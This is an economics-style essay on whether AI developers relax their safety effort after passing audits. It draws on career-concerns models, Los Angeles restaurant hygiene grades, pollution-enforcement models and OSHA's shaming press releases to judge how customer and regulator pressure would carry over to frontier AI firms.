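In Holmström's career-concerns model, employers judge a worker's ability from his results, so he puts in extra effort to look abler than he is. He has most reason to do this early on, when employers know little about him, and less as their opinion settles. If their first impression is as informative as one year's results, the latest year's results count for half of their judgement after the first year, a third after the second and one-eleventh after the tenth.

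Applied to audits, the model predicts that effort will decline over a long series of passes, with no sudden drop after the first. But the decline depends on ability staying the same. As Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn point out, reputation can motivate people in the long run only if something keeps renewing the uncertainty about them. AI developers replace their models often, so customers have good reason to keep checking. The incentive could still fade if customers decided that a developer was careful in general and stopped checking each new model.

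Other customers never learn how a supplier behaves, because they ask only whether it has a certificate. A purchasing department that files the certificate and looks again when it expires will not react to anything the supplier does in between. Suppliers can then comply only as far as their customers' demands and checks make it worthwhile, as the ISO-certified firms in China did.

Customers may also have little reason to care about harm that falls on other people. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 million a year and prevents $5 million of expected harm, of which only $500,000 would fall on customers. Even fully informed customers would pay no more than $500,000 to protect themselves, so pressure from them would not persuade the developer to install the safeguard, whatever its reputation. An audit pass that weakened this pressure would therefore not change the developer's decision.

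### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurants are a favourable case for customer pressure, since diners bear most of the harm from a dirty kitchen and can easily eat elsewhere. Until 1998, however, diners in Los Angeles knew little about restaurants' hygiene. County inspectors gave each restaurant a score out of 100, but used the scores only internally. They could not impose fines, and they closed a restaurant only in extreme cases, such as an infestation or two scores in a row below 60. Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that restaurants' revenue in this period did not respond to their hygiene scores.

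In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later, inspectors began giving restaurants a card to display in the window, with an A for scores of 90 or more, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. Most restaurants soon had to display the card. Inspections continued as before, usually at random and about twice a year.

Jin and Leslie estimate that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised scores by about 5%, and that a restaurant with an A earned 5% more than it would have with a B. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the grading programme began to 83% by 2003.

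Some of the improvement in scores may have come from inspectors becoming more lenient once a low score could cost a restaurant money. Jin and Leslie argued against this, citing a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) disputed that the grade cards caused the fall, arguing that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the cards appeared and that admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. Jin and Leslie replied in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). If the critics are right, the scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens, but the evidence that grades affected revenue does not depend on the hospital figures.

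Researchers can study reputation without hospital figures by comparing chain restaurants with independent ones. Someone who falls ill at one branch of a chain may avoid all the others, so a chain has more to lose from a dirty kitchen. Jin and Leslie made this comparison in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, using 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants between 1995 and 1998.

| Average hygiene score | Before the cards | After the cards |
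|---|---|---|
| Independent restaurants | about 76 | about 89 |
| Chain restaurants run by the company | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Chain restaurants run by franchisees | 81.8 | 92.9 |
| Burger King, run by the company | 87.0 | 94.0 |
| Burger King, run by franchisees | 82.1 | 94.1 |

The figures for independents are approximate, calculated from the averages for chains and for all restaurants. The raw scores also exaggerate the improvement, because the county let inspectors deduct up to 25 points for their overall impression until July 1997. That change applied to every kind of restaurant, so it distorts comparisons between them less.

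Chain restaurants were cleaner than independents before hygiene grade cards were introduced, and their lead then shrank by about half. Lower cleaning costs could explain why chains were ahead, but not why their lead shrank when customers began to see every restaurant's grade. After allowing for other differences between restaurants, Jin and Leslie found that chains were 3.7 points ahead before the cards and improved by 3.9 points less afterwards. By their rough estimate, reputation had already given chains about 70% of the improvement that the cards later brought to independents.

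The franchisees' scores show how an organisation can benefit from a reputation that others maintain. A franchisee keeps all the money saved by cleaning less, but shares the damage to the chain's reputation with every other branch. At Burger King, franchised branches scored almost five points lower than company-run ones until the cards gave each branch its own grade. The evidence from branches that changed hands is less consistent. Before the cards, average scores rose at the 34 branches that passed from a franchisee to the company, but also at the 20 that passed from the company to a franchisee. New owners of either kind may have made improvements.

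A reputation for one quality does not necessarily extend to another. The Zagat guide reviewed restaurants' food, décor and service but not their hygiene. Before the cards were introduced, restaurants in the guide had an average hygiene score of 77.4, barely above the 76.8 for all restaurants, and afterwards they scored slightly below average. Similarly, customers may admire an AI developer for its capable models without knowing much about its safety work.

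The Los Angeles studies show how restaurants respond when customers can see a grade, but they do not separately follow those that had just earned an A. The share of restaurants with an A kept rising, which is some indirect evidence that most did not relax for long after earning one. If most had, inspectors would have caught many of them and lowered their grades, because most inspections were random, and the share would probably have stopped rising.

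Leslie warned against applying the lesson everywhere in an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). His example is report cards for American health insurers, who might work towards the best grade even if the criteria were wrong. Most people agree on what a clean kitchen is, but they agree much less about what makes an AI developer safe, so a single grade would leave developers more room to improve their grade without becoming safer.

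### Regulators who inspect a proven firm less

Unlike voters and customers, a regulator can change how often it checks a firm. Varas and colleagues note that an agency may punish a firm by inspecting it more, but leave this out of their model. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, Harrington (1988) built his model around this kind of punishment to explain why many American plants obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were infrequent and fines were small.

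Suppose compliance costs a plant $100,000 a year and the largest possible fine is $50,000. If the regulator treats all plants alike, none will comply, even if an inspector comes every year, because the fine is cheaper.

The regulator can do better by keeping two lists. Each year it inspects 20% of the plants on a trusted list and moves any violators to a watched list, without fining them. It inspects 80% of the plants on the watched list, fines violators and returns those that comply to the trusted list. Money a year from now is worth 90% as much to a plant as money today.

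A plant on the watched list can choose between two courses:

- If it violates the rules, it pays an average of 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000 in fines and stays on the list.
- If it complies, it pays $100,000 but has an 80% chance of starting next year on the trusted list, where it can avoid a year's compliance costs. That chance is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × $100,000 = $72,000 today, so complying really costs $28,000.

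The plant therefore complies until an inspector clears it, and then stops. While it is on the trusted list, breaking the rules has an expected cost of only $18,000 (0.2 × 0.9 × $100,000). The plant breaks the rules for five years on average, complies for about 15 months, and then repeats the cycle. At any time, a fifth of plants comply, and the regulator inspects 32% of all plants a year.

In this example, passing causes a plant's effort to fall, and the regulator intends this because the chance to relax is the plant's reward for complying. If the regulator inspected 80% of the trusted plants too, plants would gain less from being on the trusted list, and those on the watched list would stop complying as well. The fall is still fade-out, not slack in the strict sense, because a plant that had never faced inspection would not comply at all.

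In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency treats plants that repeatedly break air pollution rules. The agency can designate such a plant a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines. The researchers fitted a model of plants and the regulator to enforcement data, and they estimate that pollution damage would rise by 164% if the agency stopped escalating but held fines constant. This estimate comes from a simulation rather than an experiment, and it measures the value of the whole system, so it does not show how much plants relax after a clean inspection.

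Unlike Harrington's plants, some firms don't base their safety effort only on expected penalties. California's random safety inspections reduced injuries for about five years even though typical fines were small.

Two lists also work better for small, gradual harms than for catastrophic ones. A regulator can tolerate five years of slightly excessive smoke from a trusted plant if it gets more compliance overall. But five years of neglect is too risky at a firm where one failure could be catastrophic, because scrutiny would increase only after the harm was done.

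### Publicised violations

Regulators can also publicize violations so that others can judge the violator. In 2009, the US workplace safety agency OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces with large penalties for breaking safety rules. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the agency's penalty cutoff for these releases. Workplaces just above the cutoff generally received a press release, while those just below it did not, although their violations were about equally serious.

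After an OSHA press release, other workplaces complied better with the rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The evidence suggests that employers mainly wanted to avoid a costly reaction from their own workers. Workers bear the harm from an unsafe workplace, see much of what happens there, and can leave.

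AI developers depend on specialists who are hard to replace, so their employees might exert similar pressure after a bad audit report. Employees can also watch safety work continuously, which customers cannot. But they may be less at risk than factory workers from harm their employer could cause, and some hold shares that would lose value in a scandal.

Johnson measured improvement at other workplaces after one workplace's failure was publicized. This is a reason to publish bad findings, but not evidence about the effect of passing an audit.

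### Which assumptions hold for AI developers

In the electoral model, a proven mayor usually faces an unknown challenger. But frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and their customers know most of them. In the earlier example, the proven mayor could reduce his effort from 0.8 to 0.48 because voters expected no more from a challenger. If the challenger were also a proven mayor, known to make an effort of 0.8, the incumbent would have to match him.

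This competition works only if customers can see which developer is more careful. Between audits, a rival's safety effort is as hard to observe as the developer's own, so two proven developers could both relax without losing customers to each other. Customers also choose an AI model for its abilities and price, so a developer whose model was clearly better at their work might keep them despite a visible fall in safety.

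Business buyers can resemble voters more than diners do, because they may get only occasional chances to keep or replace a supplier. A bank that has built its software around one developer's model cannot switch quickly, and may reconsider only when its contract comes up for renewal. If every alternative looks riskier than a developer with a clean audit, that developer has some room to reduce its safety effort without losing the contract.

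Voters cannot credibly threaten to dismiss a proven mayor, which leaves the mayor room to reduce effort. A customer can remove that room with a strict rule about certificates. A bank that forbids its departments to use uncertified models would drop a developer that lost its certificate, even if the bank's engineers still preferred that developer. However, the rule protects only the work that the certificate covers, and it has little force between audits unless the certifier can withdraw the certificate early.

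The assumption that the judges bear the harm is the least realistic one for AI. Some failures, such as a leak of customer data, hurt the developer's customers. But if criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the patients may have no connection with the developer. Customers might leave out of disgust or fear for their own reputations, but it would be unwise to count on that.

Regulators can in principle act for these outsiders. In the safeguard example, customers would pay $500,000 towards a measure that costs $1 million, so a regulator would have to make leaving it out cost the developer another $500,000 a year on average. If the regulator had a 10% chance of detecting the missing safeguard each year, the fine would need to be at least $5 million. A regulator that could not impose fines would have to rely on publicity, and therefore on customers, who do not bear most of the harm.

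Voluntary reviews of AI developers have the same weakness, but the European Commission can fine OpenAI if it breaches the Digital Services Act.

### Whether the prediction carries over

The best argument for applying the electoral prediction to AI is that buyers know little about safety effort and may keep trusting a proven developer for a long time. Long contracts and a shortage of convincing rivals strengthen this argument. A developer under pressure to release its next model would also have an obvious use for the time and money saved by reducing safety effort.

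However, a developer earns more from every customer it keeps, so it has a reason to do better than a politician who needs only enough votes to win. A serious accident would be public, and a trusted developer would have the most to lose. Even in Puerto Rico, where voters chose between two candidates on a fixed date, the corruption figures did not confirm that mayors with clean reports relaxed.

The prediction therefore seems weak for harms that customers would suffer and soon notice. It is more plausible for hidden weaknesses that mainly endanger outsiders, but for a different reason than in the electoral model. The developer would not be relying on customers' trust to reduce its effort, because customers were never paying for that part of its safety work. If its effort depended on the auditor or the regulator, that effort would fall when they stopped checking.

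Whether a regulator stops inspecting firms that have passed may depend partly on how many firms it oversees. An agency responsible for thousands of plants has to ration its inspections, and Harrington's two lists are a clever way to do that, but one with only five or six frontier developers to oversee could keep inspecting those that had passed.
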